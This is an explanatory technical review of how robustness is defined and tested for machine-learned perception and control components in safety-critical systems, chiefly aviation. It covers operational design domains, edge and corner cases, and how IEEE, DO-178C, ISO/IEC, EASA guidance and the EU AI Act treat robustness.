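# Robustness of learned perception and control components to faults, unusual inputs and unseen situations

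## What counts as an out-of-specification input to a learned component

A learned component is one part of a larger system, and its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Examples include a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images and one that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The component also includes the software that prepares the model's inputs and converts its outputs into a form the rest of the system can use. Engineers write a specification for the component that states the requirements it has to meet and the conditions in which they apply. Robustness is, roughly, the ability to keep behaving acceptably under faults, abnormal inputs or difficult conditions, though safety standards differ on the exact wording. Judging whether a component is robust therefore requires knowing which inputs count as abnormal, and this is harder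 to settle for learned components than for ordinary software.

### The distinction in ordinary software

In *Software quality*, the opening chapter of his textbook *Object-Oriented Software Construction*, Bertrand Meyer draws the classic distinction between correctness and robustness. Correctness is the ability of software to perform its tasks as the specification defines them. Robustness is its ability to react appropriately to abnormal conditions, which Meyer defines as those the specification does not cover. Whether a case is abnormal therefore depends on the specification, and widening the specification makes some abnormal cases normal. For example, if the specification of a booking program prescribes an error message for a mistyped date, then a mistyped date is a normal case. Meyer grants that this looks paradoxical, but argues that any other test of normality would be subjective.

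A specification defines no task for inputs outside it, so we can require less of a system that receives one. Meyer (2006), in *Dependable Software*, requires only that the system prevent damage. A compiler has no correct output for a file of payroll data, and no specification of access-control software defines what should happen once the building has burned down, but the program can still stop cleanly or report a problem. Meyer adds that a system must be able to detect that an input is outside the specification to prevent damage from it. This condition matters a good deal for learned components.

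The same survey separates robustness, which concerns mistaken use, from security, which concerns hostile use. Inputs crafted to fool a neural network raise a related problem, but unlike faults and bad weather, they come from an attacker who searches for weaknesses.

A failure is a malfunction of the software in operation. A fault is a departure from the properties the product should have, in the code, the specification or the underlying hardware. Meyer uses "error" for the wrong human decision that introduced the fault. In machine learning, an error is a disagreement between a model's output and the required output. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA memorandum on aircraft, uses the word in the machine learning sense.

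### Examples in place of requirements

Meyer's line presupposes a document that lets a reader work out what the program should do for any covered input. Engineers tend to use machine learning for tasks where nobody can write such a document. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) describes a component that estimates a helicopter's weight from 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power. No obvious formula links these to the weight, so the developers cannot specify the expected output for a given input. Instead, they require the average error of the estimates to stay below a threshold, which means a single estimate can be badly wrong without breaching the requirement.

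The developers can state where the requirement applies by listing the ranges of flight conditions in which the estimator has to work. They also require it to mark its output as invalid when the inputs fall outside those ranges. Such a stated set of conditions is called an operational design domain (ODD).

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, describes the difficulty using two functions, the trained model *f* and the true relation *g* between inputs and required outputs. The model is correct when *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) for every input *x* in its input space. But developers usually know the value of *g* only for labelled examples.

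The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that the data are, in effect, the specification, and will always be incomplete because nobody can collect every combination of inputs. Between the examples, safety depends on the assumption that the model behaves smoothly, that is, that an input between two training examples should get an output between theirs. A model can also learn a rule from the examples that nobody intended. One classifier built to tell bears from dogs relied on snow in the background, so a bear on grass was an unusual input for the model even though it was an ordinary one under the classifier's written purpose.

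Certification of aircraft software normally depends on tracing each low-level requirement back to a higher-level one. In a learned component, the data encode the low-level requirements, and Agogino and colleagues point out that developers cannot readily trace them in the same way for functions such as perception. A learned component therefore has both a written specification and a set of examples, and an input can fall within one but outside the other.

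### A camera that looks for No Entry signs

In an example from Pai, adapted from an earlier design, an aircraft taxis around an airport where No Entry signs mark the restricted areas. Pre-processing turns video from a forward-facing camera into images of the kind used in training, and a neural network classifies each image as containing a No Entry sign or not. Post-processing confirms a sign if the network detects one in enough of a short run of images, and a controller then warns the crew. The learned component consists of the pre-processing, the network and the post-processing.

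The pilots remain the main protection here, and the alert is a backup in case they are distracted. How much a missed sign matters depends on the pilots' role. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes a similar system that also uses a forward-facing aircraft camera. Assurance levels set how rigorously a system must be developed, based on how severe a failure would be. This system needs only the lowest level while the pilot keeps full control, but a variant that supports fully autonomous taxiing could need one of the two highest.

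To keep his derivation simple, Pai assumes that the camera works, is calibrated and is firmly mounted; that the image data arrive uncorrupted and in order; that pre-processing adds nothing unwanted; and that the scene contains no object that could be mistaken for a No Entry sign. These assumptions are reasonable for deriving a requirement, but most of them will eventually fail at a working airport. If, for example, the ODD covers taxiing by day, in dry weather or rain, with a healthy camera, four kinds of problem look the same from the cockpit, because in each the alert may not come.

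A fault can change a network's input or the network itself. A cracked lens produces strange images, while a flipped bit in the network's stored weights leaves the images ordinary but changes the function that processes them. Whether either fault lies outside the specification depends on what the developers wrote. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues), which feeds into aviation guidance on machine learning, includes "system health" among the parameters of an ODD. The system health parameters state whether a system must work only when everything is intact or must also cope with faults such as a failed sensor. If the ODD includes a cracked lens, it is a normal case in Meyer's sense, and missing a sign is incorrect behaviour.

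The aircraft may turn toward a sign with the low sun directly behind it. This input is rare, but the ODD allows it and a handful of training images show it. Because the specification covers it, missing the sign is a failure of correctness. People often call such a miss a lack of robustness, partly because the requirement is statistical and so hides the failure. Training favours common cases over uncommon ones, as the National Academies note, and a detector that misses every backlit sign can still meet a required average if backlit signs are a small enough share of the test images.

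If a system's operational design domain (ODD) covers only daylight and night falls before the aircraft reaches the gate, the input is then outside the ODD. The specification no longer guarantees detection, and the system can only be required to recognise the situation and do no harm.

An input can be in specification and still be out of distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the training data. Suppose an aircraft's operational design domain (ODD) includes rain, but its learned component was trained only on images taken in dry weather. An image taken in rain is in specification, so the requirement applies in full, but it is also OOD. Nothing in the specification identifies this problem, and the aircraft would pass a check of the weather against the ODD and continue.

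### Two boundaries, and a third

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish the inputs that comply with the ODD, the inputs that resemble the training data, and the inputs on which the model is right. In principle, none of these regions determines the others, so a model can succeed on an unfamiliar input and fail on a familiar one. The last region is theoretical, because drawing it would require the true answer for every possible input.

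Their own case study shows how easily training data can include images from outside the ODD. The task is to find the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The ODD requires clear daylight with no fog or rain, and the aircraft must be inside an approach cone, which limits its distance, its position relative to the runway and its attitude. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 images in an existing training set, about 64%, were inside the cone. They discarded the rest before training.

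A runway can also satisfy every clause of the ODD but look quite unlike any in the training images. After a further split, those images showed 22 runways.

The boundary that engineers can check during operation may be looser than the one they wrote down. For some tests, the team added artificial fog, blur and noise to images without changing the recorded position and attitude. The written ODD excludes fog, but the data set has no record of the weather, so the automatic check covered only the cone and passed foggy images.

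Agogino and colleagues instead treat every input consistent with the ODD as in-distribution by definition, because developers have to sample their data according to the ODD. This is better read as a rule for collecting data than as a fact about any particular data set. It holds only to the extent that the collection succeeded, and the case study is a fair example of how well collection can succeed. Even a thorough data set becomes outdated. The National Academies observe that systems in open environments encounter new objects, such as a new type of vehicle, without leaving their domain.

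### Edge cases, corner cases, outliers and novelties

Most writing on autonomous systems uses "edge case" and "corner case" loosely. Kaakai and colleagues define them by where an input lies relative to the limits of the operational design domain (ODD). In their example, a component used during take-off has an ODD with two parameters: speed, from Mach 0 to 0.4, and altitude, from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. The model inside the component has a smaller ODD, which starts at sea level because too few data exist for take-offs from below it.

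| Category | Meaning | Take-off example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nominal | In the interior of the ODD, and correct with respect to the requirements | Mach 0.1 at sea level, for the component |
| Edge case | Exactly one parameter at its limit | The same point, for the model |
| Corner case, feasible | Several parameters at their limits, inside the ODD | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet, for the component |
| Corner case, infeasible | Several parameters at their limits, in a combination outside the ODD | Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, where no runway exists |
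| Outlier | Outside the ODD | A heavy cargo aircraft taking off faster than Mach 0.4 |
| Inlier | Inside the ODD only because of a data-handling mistake | 20,000 feet recorded as 2,000 |
| Novelty | Inside the ODD as written, but outside it if the developers had listed a missing parameter | Take-off in unusually warm air |

The paper's formal definition of a corner case requires "at least one" parameter to be at its limit, which would make every edge case a corner case too. Its examples, and its statement that the categories do not overlap, suggest that a corner case needs two or more parameters at their limits, so the table uses that definition.

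An input's category depends on the ODD in question. Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet is a corner case for the component but an outlier for the model, so another part of the component has to handle it. Outliers should not always be rejected. If cargo aircraft regularly exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off, the specification may be wrong, and the remedy is to raise the limit. This is Meyer's widening of the specification, prompted by experience in service.

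Novelty is a difficult category because an input can be unusual in a way the ODD does not list. The Mach number is speed relative to the local speed of sound, which rises with temperature, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number in warm air. If the ODD lists only speed and altitude, the model can receive ordinary values for both at an unusual temperature and produce an output suited to different conditions. For the sign detector, an airport might fit its signs with new lamps that flicker on camera, when the ODD lists daylight, weather and taxi speed but not sign lighting. The flickering sign would then fall within the ODD as written, though probably not as intended. Kaakai and colleagues warn that monitoring during operation may never reveal such an input, because developers who knew which feature to watch would have made it an ODD parameter. At best, a check on the output may detect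 an implausible value.

How often do developers miss a parameter? Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, expect it to be common in complex systems. Experts can often state the range of a single parameter. The relations between parameters are much harder, for instance how the proper landing speed varies with weather and visibility. Their proposal is to derive the ODD from recorded data. Each recorded operating condition *i* gets a bell-shaped function *α<sub>i</sub>*(*x*), which equals 1 at that condition and falls toward 0 with distance, and the method combines them:

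*α*(*x*) = 1 − ∏<sub>*i*</sub> (1 − *α<sub>i</sub>*(*x*))

*α*(*x*) is close to 1 when *x* lies near at least one recorded condition. A new condition counts as inside the ODD if *α*(*x*) reaches a threshold, which the developers calibrate on conditions they held back. If a condition known to be unacceptable reaches the threshold, the method narrows the functions around it until its score falls below the threshold.

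This captures relations between parameters that no expert wrote down, but only if the parameters were recorded, so air temperature would still have to be in the data. It also limits the specification to the conditions in the records. If nobody recorded a wet taxiway, the ODD excludes rain, and the sign detector's missing rain data no longer counts as a gap. The aircraft still has to taxi in the rain, but the developers no longer have an independent statement of its operating conditions to check their data against.

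## How standards and laws define robustness

Even after an input has been identified as abnormal, an engineer needs to know which aspect of the learned component's behaviour must be preserved, how much disturbance it must tolerate, and how much loss of performance is acceptable. Standards committees have defined robustness for software since at least 1990 and for AI since about 2020, and the European Union made it a legal requirement in 2024. Their definitions differ on all three points, though they look similar at first.

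### Four questions for a definition

The philosophers Timo Freiesleben and Thomas Grote argue in *Beyond Generalization* (2023) that calling a model robust means little unless one specifies what must be preserved, against which changes, over what range of those changes, and with what tolerance. The model is then robust if no change within the range moves the preserved quantity by more than the tolerance.

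An engineer might claim that, on a taxiing aircraft, the share of No Entry signs that a detector finds drops by at most two percentage points in rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour. In this claim, the detection rate is the property to be preserved, rain is the change, 10 millimetres an hour is the limit of the range, and two points is the tolerance. The claim can be true while a very similar one is false. The detector may work in rain but not in low sun, or in steady rain but not in a downpour. It may also keep its average detection rate across all airports while missing nearly every sign at one of them, so it matters a lot whether the engineer chose to preserve the average or the rate at each airport.

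No standard or law discussed here specifies all four. Each leaves some of them to a developer, a regulator or a later standard.

### The definitions side by side

The oldest definition is in IEEE 610.12, a glossary of software terms that the engineers' association IEEE published in 1990. It defines robustness as the degree to which a system can function correctly with invalid inputs or in a stressful environment. The successor glossary, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, keeps this definition. DO-178C, the guidance that manufacturers follow to get aircraft software approved, defines robustness similarly, as the extent to which software continues to operate correctly despite abnormal inputs and conditions.

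ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, defines a "robust design" in nearly the same terms as the IEEE. An accompanying note explains what robustness means in each context: for software, the response to abnormal inputs; for hardware, immunity to environmental stress over the service life; and for the standard as a whole, safe behaviour at boundaries. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this automotive work to AI. It covers harm from inadequate outputs as well as from hardware faults, so it applies to a perception model that runs exactly as built but misses a pedestrian.

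The international committee for AI standards defines robustness differently. Its texts include a vocabulary (ISO/IEC 22989), a series on assessing the robustness of neural networks (ISO/IEC 24029) and a quality model (ISO/IEC 25059). *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) compares these and other standards, several of them in draft. Their definitions share the idea that a robust AI system can "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances".

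The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives its own definition of robustness in Issue 02 of its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in March 2024. Article 15 of the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires "high-risk" AI systems, the category subject to the Act's heaviest duties, to be robust, but it contains no definition of robustness in the strict sense.

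| Text | What must be preserved | Against which changes | Over what range | With what tolerance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IEEE 610.12 (1990), ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765 | Correct functioning | Invalid inputs, stressful environment | Open | Open, but a matter of "degree" |
| DO-178C (2011) | Correct operation | Abnormal inputs and conditions | Open | Open, but a matter of "extent" |
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Correct functioning; safe behaviour at boundaries | Invalid or abnormal inputs, environmental stress | For hardware, the service life within design limits | Open |
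| ISO/IEC TR 24028 (2020), on classifiers | Consistent classification | Departures from known inputs | Inputs not much different from known ones | Open |
| ISO/IEC 22989 (2021 draft) | Level of performance | Any, including interference and harsh environments | Any circumstances | Open |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 (2021) | Level of performance | Mainly changes in the input data | Any circumstances | Open |
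| ISO/IEC 25059 (2022 draft) | Level of performance | Unseen, biased, adversarial or invalid inputs; interference; harsh environments | Any circumstances | Open, but a matter of "degree" |
| EASA, Issue 02 (2024) | Level of performance | Limit cases, unfamiliar data, adversarial inputs | All foreseeable conditions | The applicant sets it |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 (2024) | An appropriate level of robustness, held consistently | Errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment | The system's lifecycle | As resilient as possible |

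### From correct operation to a level of performance

Wang and colleagues compare the drafts and point out that ISO/IEC 25059 uses "degree" where ISO/IEC 22989 uses "ability". They interpret the new word as stressing that robustness should be measurable. This wording is new among the AI standards, but the IEEE definition already used "degree" in 1990, and DO-178C uses "extent". The larger change is that robustness used to mean preserving correct operation and now means preserving a level of performance.

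An examiner can judge correct operation on a single input, for example by checking whether a booking program rejects the date 31 February. A level of performance has to be measured over a set of inputs, so the examiner cannot tell from one foggy image whether a detector has kept its level. The newer wording therefore suits learned components, whose requirements are often statistical, like the limit on average error for the helicopter weight estimator.

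Under the ISO/IEC wording, a worse component can count as more robust. Suppose one sign detector finds 60% of the signs in every kind of weather, and another finds 99% in dry weather and 95% in rain. The first counts as more robust because its performance does not change, although the second is better in all conditions. A developer who adopts this definition needs to set a separate minimum level of performance, or a uniformly poor component will pass.

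This consequence does not come only from the phrase "level of performance". Wang and colleagues describe an earlier survey of machine learning testing, by Zhang and colleagues, that starts from the IEEE definition and turns it into a difference:

*r* = *E*(*S*) − *E*(*δ*(*S*))

Here *E*(*S*) is the correctness of the system *S*, and *δ*(*S*) is the same system after a disturbance to its data, its learning program or the software framework under it. A smaller *r* means a more robust system. If *E* is the rate of correct answers, then in rain the 60% detector has *r* = 0 and the better one has *r* = 4 percentage points, so the 60% detector again ranks as more robust. Once correctness is a rate, any definition based only on change will favour the system that has less correctness to lose.

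### How far "any circumstances" reaches

No machine can maintain its performance under all circumstances. Tape over the lens, for example, defeats every camera-based detector. ISO/IEC 25059 gives examples of the relevant circumstances, such as biased data and external interference. These examples name types of disturbance but do not specify their severity, so they do not distinguish light rain from heavy rain.

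Some related texts define robustness more narrowly. ISO/IEC TR 24028, an overview of trustworthiness in AI, limits a classifier's robustness to familiar inputs and unknown inputs that do not differ much from them. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-2 ties robustness to a "domain", a set of possible inputs described by attributes of the environment, on the grounds that a neural network can achieve its goals only on appropriate inputs. A domain in this sense is close to an operational design domain (ODD), and it makes clear which inputs the definition covers if someone has written it down.

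EASA replaces "any circumstances" with "all foreseeable conditions", and takes its definition of "foreseeable" from existing guidance on cockpit displays, where it covers the full environment in which a system is assumed to operate, including emergencies. This is more reasonable, but whether a condition was foreseeable can still be disputed. In the take-off example from Kaakai and colleagues, the developers did not foresee the effect of unusually warm air, but an investigator might well conclude that they could have.

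The newer wording is hard to apply to invalid inputs. A completely black camera frame contains no sign to detect, so there is no detection rate to maintain. The older definitions require correct functioning, which makes sense once the specification defines a correct response, such as marking the frame as unusable. But the black frame is then no longer abnormal in Meyer's sense. Robustness in the IEEE sense can thus be correctness on a specified list of difficult inputs, whereas Meyer's sense covers only inputs outside that list. The draft of ISO/IEC 25059 includes invalid data among its circumstances, so whoever applies it has to decide what counts as good performance on such data. One workable option is to count a correct rejection as a success.

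### Reliability, correctness and security

The ISO/IEC texts differ on how robustness relates to reliability. The draft of ISO/IEC 25059 makes robustness a part of reliability, alongside maturity, availability, fault tolerance and recoverability. The drafters added robustness for AI and took the other four from the older quality model for ordinary software. Wang and colleagues find that ISO/IEC 22989 and TR 24028 instead treat reliability as part of robustness. The two arrangements conflict unless the texts define the terms differently. Wang and colleagues consider it reasonable to place robustness under reliability, because the functions of an AI system are hard to specify, but they conclude that the relationship is still not fully understood.

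EASA's definition of reliability, taken from aviation practice, suggests a reason to distinguish reliability from robustness. It defines reliability as the probability that an item performs a required function under specified conditions, without failure, for a specified time. Such a probability has no meaning for unspecified conditions, and much of the interest in robustness concerns those conditions. EASA defines robustness separately, and also defines resilience, as the ability to keep operating when an error or fault has occurred. A cracked lens therefore fits more naturally under resilience in EASA's scheme, whereas an engineer using the IEEE definition could treat it as a stressful condition, and so under robustness.

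Correctness is also closely related to robustness. The IEEE glossary has separate entries for the two, but defines robustness in terms of correct functioning. ISO/IEC 25059 separates them more sharply by putting functional correctness in a different branch of its quality model. The European Commission made a similar distinction in its request for standards for the AI Act. The request lists accuracy as item 6 and robustness as item 7, according to StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, a call for experts to join the drafting.

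Standards and laws differ on whether robustness includes resistance to deliberate attacks. ISO/IEC 25059 and EASA's paper include adversarial inputs, which are crafted to make a model fail. The German specification DIN SPEC 92001-2 also includes them, but divides robustness into adversarial robustness and robustness to data corruption, meaning unintended differences between the data used in development and the data encountered in service. Article 15 of the AI Act covers errors and faults in its paragraph on robustness, and adversarial examples in the next paragraph, on cybersecurity. A supplier could therefore report the same adversarial test as robustness evidence to an aviation authority and as cybersecurity evidence under the AI Act.

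### EASA's definition in detail

Issue 02 covers AI that assists a human (Level 1) and AI that works in a team with one (Level 2). EASA describes its objectives as a first usable set, not as definitive guidance. The document is not binding, but the agency can refer to its objectives in individual certification projects.

The glossary defines the robustness of a whole system as its ability to maintain its level of performance under all foreseeable conditions. For the "AI/ML constituent", EASA's term for roughly what the previous section called a learned component, it divides the robustness objectives into two groups, "generalisation" and "robustness in adverse conditions".

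#### Generalisation

Generalisation means performing well on new data from the same distribution as the training data. For example, a new, clear daytime image of a sign tests generalisation. Most engineers would call missing the sign a failure of correctness, and it is one in Meyer's sense. EASA's definition of robustness is therefore the broadest in this comparison, because it includes good performance on ordinary inputs.

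Objective LM-04 requires the applicant to provide quantifiable bounds on generalisation, and LM-14 requires a check of those bounds against the test data. Such a bound limits the gap *G* between the error measured during development and the error to expect in operation. It has the form

*P*(*G* < *ε*) > 1 − *δ*

where *ε* is the largest acceptable gap and *δ* is the accepted probability that the bound fails because the training data happened to be unrepresentative. EASA gives a classic example from statistical learning theory:

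*G* < √( (*d* · log(2*n*/*d*) + log(1/*δ*)) / *n* )

Here *n* is the number of training examples and *d* is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a family of models can fit. Under the formula, keeping the gap below one percentage point requires about 124,000 training examples for each unit of *d*, or about 124 billion for a family of networks with a VC dimension of one million. EASA concedes that for large models such bounds are often too loose to use without an unreasonable amount of data.

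It suggests using bounds from testing in the meantime, since these do not depend on the complexity of the model. They require a large test set that the developers have kept apart from training, but far less data than bounds that do depend on complexity. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, about 38,000 independent test images are enough to place the measured error rate within one percentage point of the true rate with 99.9% confidence, whatever the size of the network. This holds only if the test images come from the same distribution as the images in service, whereas robustness in the everyday sense is supposed to cover cases where they do not.

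#### Adverse conditions

EASA's adverse conditions include edge and corner cases, out-of-distribution cases, adversarial cases and singular points (where a mathematical function stops being well behaved). Three objectives require the applicant to address these conditions.

Before training, LM-02 requires the applicant to document, among other things, the metrics for the model's robustness and stability and the acceptable level of each. EASA sets no levels and remarks that they generally depend on the use case, so the applicant must propose and justify the tolerance in Freiesleben and Grote's sense. For stability metrics, however, EASA requires the range of disturbance sizes to be representative of the ODD. If the ODD includes dusk, for example, a stability test with a tenth of the noise that the sign detector's camera produces at dusk would not be enough.

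LM-12 requires the applicant to verify the trained model's stability over the whole ODD. A model is stable if a small change in its input, such as sensor noise, causes only a small change in its output. The tests must include ordinary cases, singular points, edge cases and corner cases. Stability does not ensure correct output, because a network that answers "no sign" to every image is also perfectly stable.

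LM-13 concerns robustness in adverse conditions and again includes performance. As evidence, EASA suggests test cases at the limits of the ODD, such as snow and fog for computer vision, along with out-of-distribution and "adversarial" cases. EASA uses "adversarial" more broadly than security research does, for any case that does not derive from the requirements but might still disturb the expected behaviour.

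EASA sees promise in formal methods, which use mathematical proof instead of sampling, but notes that for now they seem to work only locally, around individual inputs. They may be more useful as a search tool. An optimisation algorithm can search for inputs that make the model fail, as an attacker would, and developers can add these inputs to the training data and retrain. EASA warns elsewhere that returning to earlier steps in this way may invalidate the test data, so developers may then need a new, independent test set.

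After training, engineers convert the model into a form that runs on the aircraft's computer. Objectives IMP-09 and IMP-10 repeat the stability and robustness checks on the converted model. The suggested evidence for IMP-10 again includes out-of-distribution cases but no longer includes adversarial ones, possibly because a separate objective requires engineers to check that the conversion has not damaged the model's properties.

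#### What counts as passing an out-of-distribution test

Including out-of-distribution cases among the adverse conditions creates a difficulty that the objectives do not resolve, because the term covers very different inputs. According to the glossary, data collected at another time, and possibly in another environment, are likely to be out of distribution. On this reading, much of what an aircraft meets in service is out of distribution to some extent, and so is an unrelated image such as a photograph of a kitchen.

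An image taken in rain and one taken at night are both out of distribution for the sign detector trained only on dry weather, but only the rain image is within its ODD. Both could end up in the same set of LM-13 test cases, and LM-13 does not set different expected results for them. EASA would call only the night image an "outlier", but its list of adverse conditions does not include outliers.

The most sensible reading follows from EASA's entry for the ODD, under which a constituent operates nominally only when the ODD's conditions are satisfied. The detector should then maintain its detection rate on the rain image, which the ODD covers, but on the night image, which falls outside the ODD, it only needs to detect that it should not be trusted. An applicant who reports one score over a mixed set would hide this difference. Sorting out-of-distribution tests by whether the ODD covers them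 takes little extra work and determines whether a miss counts as a breach.

### EASA's drafts since Issue 02

EASA has published two further drafts. The first is a rulemaking proposal, NPA 2025-07, dated 10 November 2025. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that it was open for comment for three months and that a second proposal would follow in 2026. According to EASA's summary, the proposal is meant to give aviation detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which contains Article 15. The terms of reference for this work, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base it on Issue 02, so the robustness objectives above are not binding today but are the starting point for future rules.

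The other is Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, published on 3 June 2026 and open for comment until 12 August. EASA (2026) described the additions as reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 applications, where the human may be remote or absent, and did not mention any change to the definition of robustness. On 5 December 2026 the EASA consultation page still offered only the proposed version, so Issue 02 remains the latest final text and the one to cite.

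The agency does not use the term entirely consistently, however. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) suggested asking applicants how they verify that a model meets "generalisation and robustness properties". This wording lists generalisation alongside robustness, whereas the glossary makes it one half of robustness. The drafting may just be loose, but an applicant who receives the question should find out which sense the authority means.

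Engineers from industry are also drafting an aviation standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, whose progress EASA follows.

### Article 15 and its unfinished standard

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment, especially those arising from interaction with people or other systems. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. A system with a fragile model could therefore, in principle, be robust enough under Article 15 if it detects problems and stops safely. EASA's LM-13, by contrast, tests the trained model itself.

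*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal and technical analysis of the Act's article on these requirements, concludes that both require resilience against disruptions of performance. The provision does not specify how much resilience is required or how to measure it. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the Act's horizontal approach, in which one set of general obligations covers every kind of AI system and technical standards are supposed to provide the detail. The lack of thresholds has also drawn criticism.

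Article 15 will apply directly to, for instance, a learned safety component in road traffic management, or to AI in many medical devices. It does not apply directly to aircraft and motor vehicles, the machines in most of this field's examples. For these, the Act obliges the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules under existing laws for those sectors. Article 108 sets this obligation for aviation, and NPA 2025-07 is a result.

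Nor does it apply yet. The original date for most high-risk systems was 2 August 2026. An amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before that date, as the National Law Review reported. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, the new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those in biometrics, employment or essential services
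- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems embedded in products that fall under EU product safety law, as listed in Section A of the Act's Annex I

Late standards were one of the reasons for the delay. The agreed text in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) cites their "delayed preparation" among the causes of a heavier burden on companies than expected. The standards matter because, when a provider follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. A harmonised standard is one that the Commission requested and then listed in the EU's Official Journal.

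No such standard exists for robustness. When Tamponi and colleagues wrote in November 2025, the only robustness standard the EU had adopted was ISO/IEC TR 24029-1. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC took it over in December 2023 (CEN-CENELEC, *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, 2023). It is a technical report that gives an overview of assessment methods, so a provider cannot use it to claim that a system complies. The register of DIN, the German standards body, lists a third part of the international series, on statistical methods, as a draft international standard (DIN, *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*).

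CEN and CENELEC first planned to cover accuracy and robustness together in the European standard meant for Article 15, as Part 2 of a "trustworthiness framework" numbered EN 18229. The last stage entry in the Serbian standards institute's record of that draft, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework*, is dated 5 May 2026. AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisor, singled out the draft as a key reference in a non-binding guide to the robustness duty. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed transparency as the subject of Part 2 and included no part on robustness. Two new projects began on 4 August 2026, Part 4 on accuracy and Part 5 on robustness, the latter listed in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. The committee thus returned to treating accuracy and robustness separately, as the Commission's original request did.

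Part 5 began sixteen months before the first application date. CEN and CENELEC had already turned to faster procedures in October 2025, which they called "exceptional and temporary" in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). On 19 October 2026, the Commission announced the listing of the first harmonised standard under the Act, the quality management standard EN 18286, as Ingenieros.es reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman called on the Commission to make the work of the standards organisations more open, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

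Harmonised standards are voluntary, and the new dates are fixed. If Part 5 is late, the duty in Article 15 will still apply. The Commission could then adopt common specifications. If it does not, each provider will have to choose what to preserve, against which changes, over what range and with what tolerance, and justify these choices to the authorities.

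## Robustness as a pass-or-fail requirement

Software engineers had a working way to settle these choices long before anyone trained a neural network for an aircraft. They specify how a component must respond to abnormal inputs, give it such inputs, and check whether it responds as specified. This turns the abnormal case into a normal one in Meyer's sense, which supporters of the approach see as its purpose.

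Pass-or-fail requirements suit ordinary software because, apart from timing effects, it does the same thing every time it receives the same input in the same state. One failed test therefore proves that a defect exists, and a supplier and a regulator can rerun the test if they disagree. Safety analysis in aviation relies on this. Redman, Ward and Carrico (2020) explain in *AFE 87*, an aerospace industry report, that safety assessments do not include a failure rate for software. Engineers instead give each piece of software an assurance level, from A for catastrophic hazards to E for no effect on safety, and assume that the work required at that level keeps design errors from contributing to a hazard. A component that responds properly 97% of the time is hard to fit into such an analysis.

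### Robustness test cases in DO-178C

DO-178C, the guidance for aircraft software, divides tests into normal range cases and robustness cases. In a robustness case, the tester deliberately gives the software an input it should not receive. Suppose a function accepts airspeeds from 0 to 400 knots. Nobody can test every value outside that range, so the tester sorts the invalid values into equivalence classes, groups in which testing one value is as good as testing any other. This function has two such classes, negative speeds and speeds above 400 knots, and the tester might use −50 and 900 knots to represent them.

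In the US Navy report *Equivalence Class Testing*, Cantone (2020) proposes that one input can represent a whole class if every input in the class makes the program follow the same path through its code. If the program handles every speed above 400 knots with the same few lines, which discard the reading and raise a flag, then 900 and 9,000 knots test the same thing.

Other robustness tests target functions that accumulate values over time, such as filters. The tester tries to push a running total past the largest number its storage can hold, to see whether the software catches the overflow. For software that moves between states, the tester tries to provoke changes that the requirements forbid, for instance by commanding a thrust reverser to deploy in flight. DO-178C also calls for tests of abnormal start-up conditions, corrupted incoming data and calculations that overrun their time slot.

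Tests like these can reveal missing code, such as a check for negative airspeed that nobody wrote. Engineers often judge a test suite by coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute, but coverage doesn't detect a missing check because there is no line to execute. The blog post *Mutation Testing* (2016) makes this point and adds that software is typically not robust until someone has run tests like these on it.

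### Ballista

The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 after its guidance software tried to store a number too large for a 16-bit variable. The software came from Ariane 4, whose flight path never produced such a large value. *Automated Robustness Testing of Off-the-Shelf Software Components* (Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek, 1998) uses this loss to argue that reused components need robustness tests, even though the buyer may have neither their source code nor a full specification. The paper's method, Ballista, needs only a list of a function's parameters and their data types.

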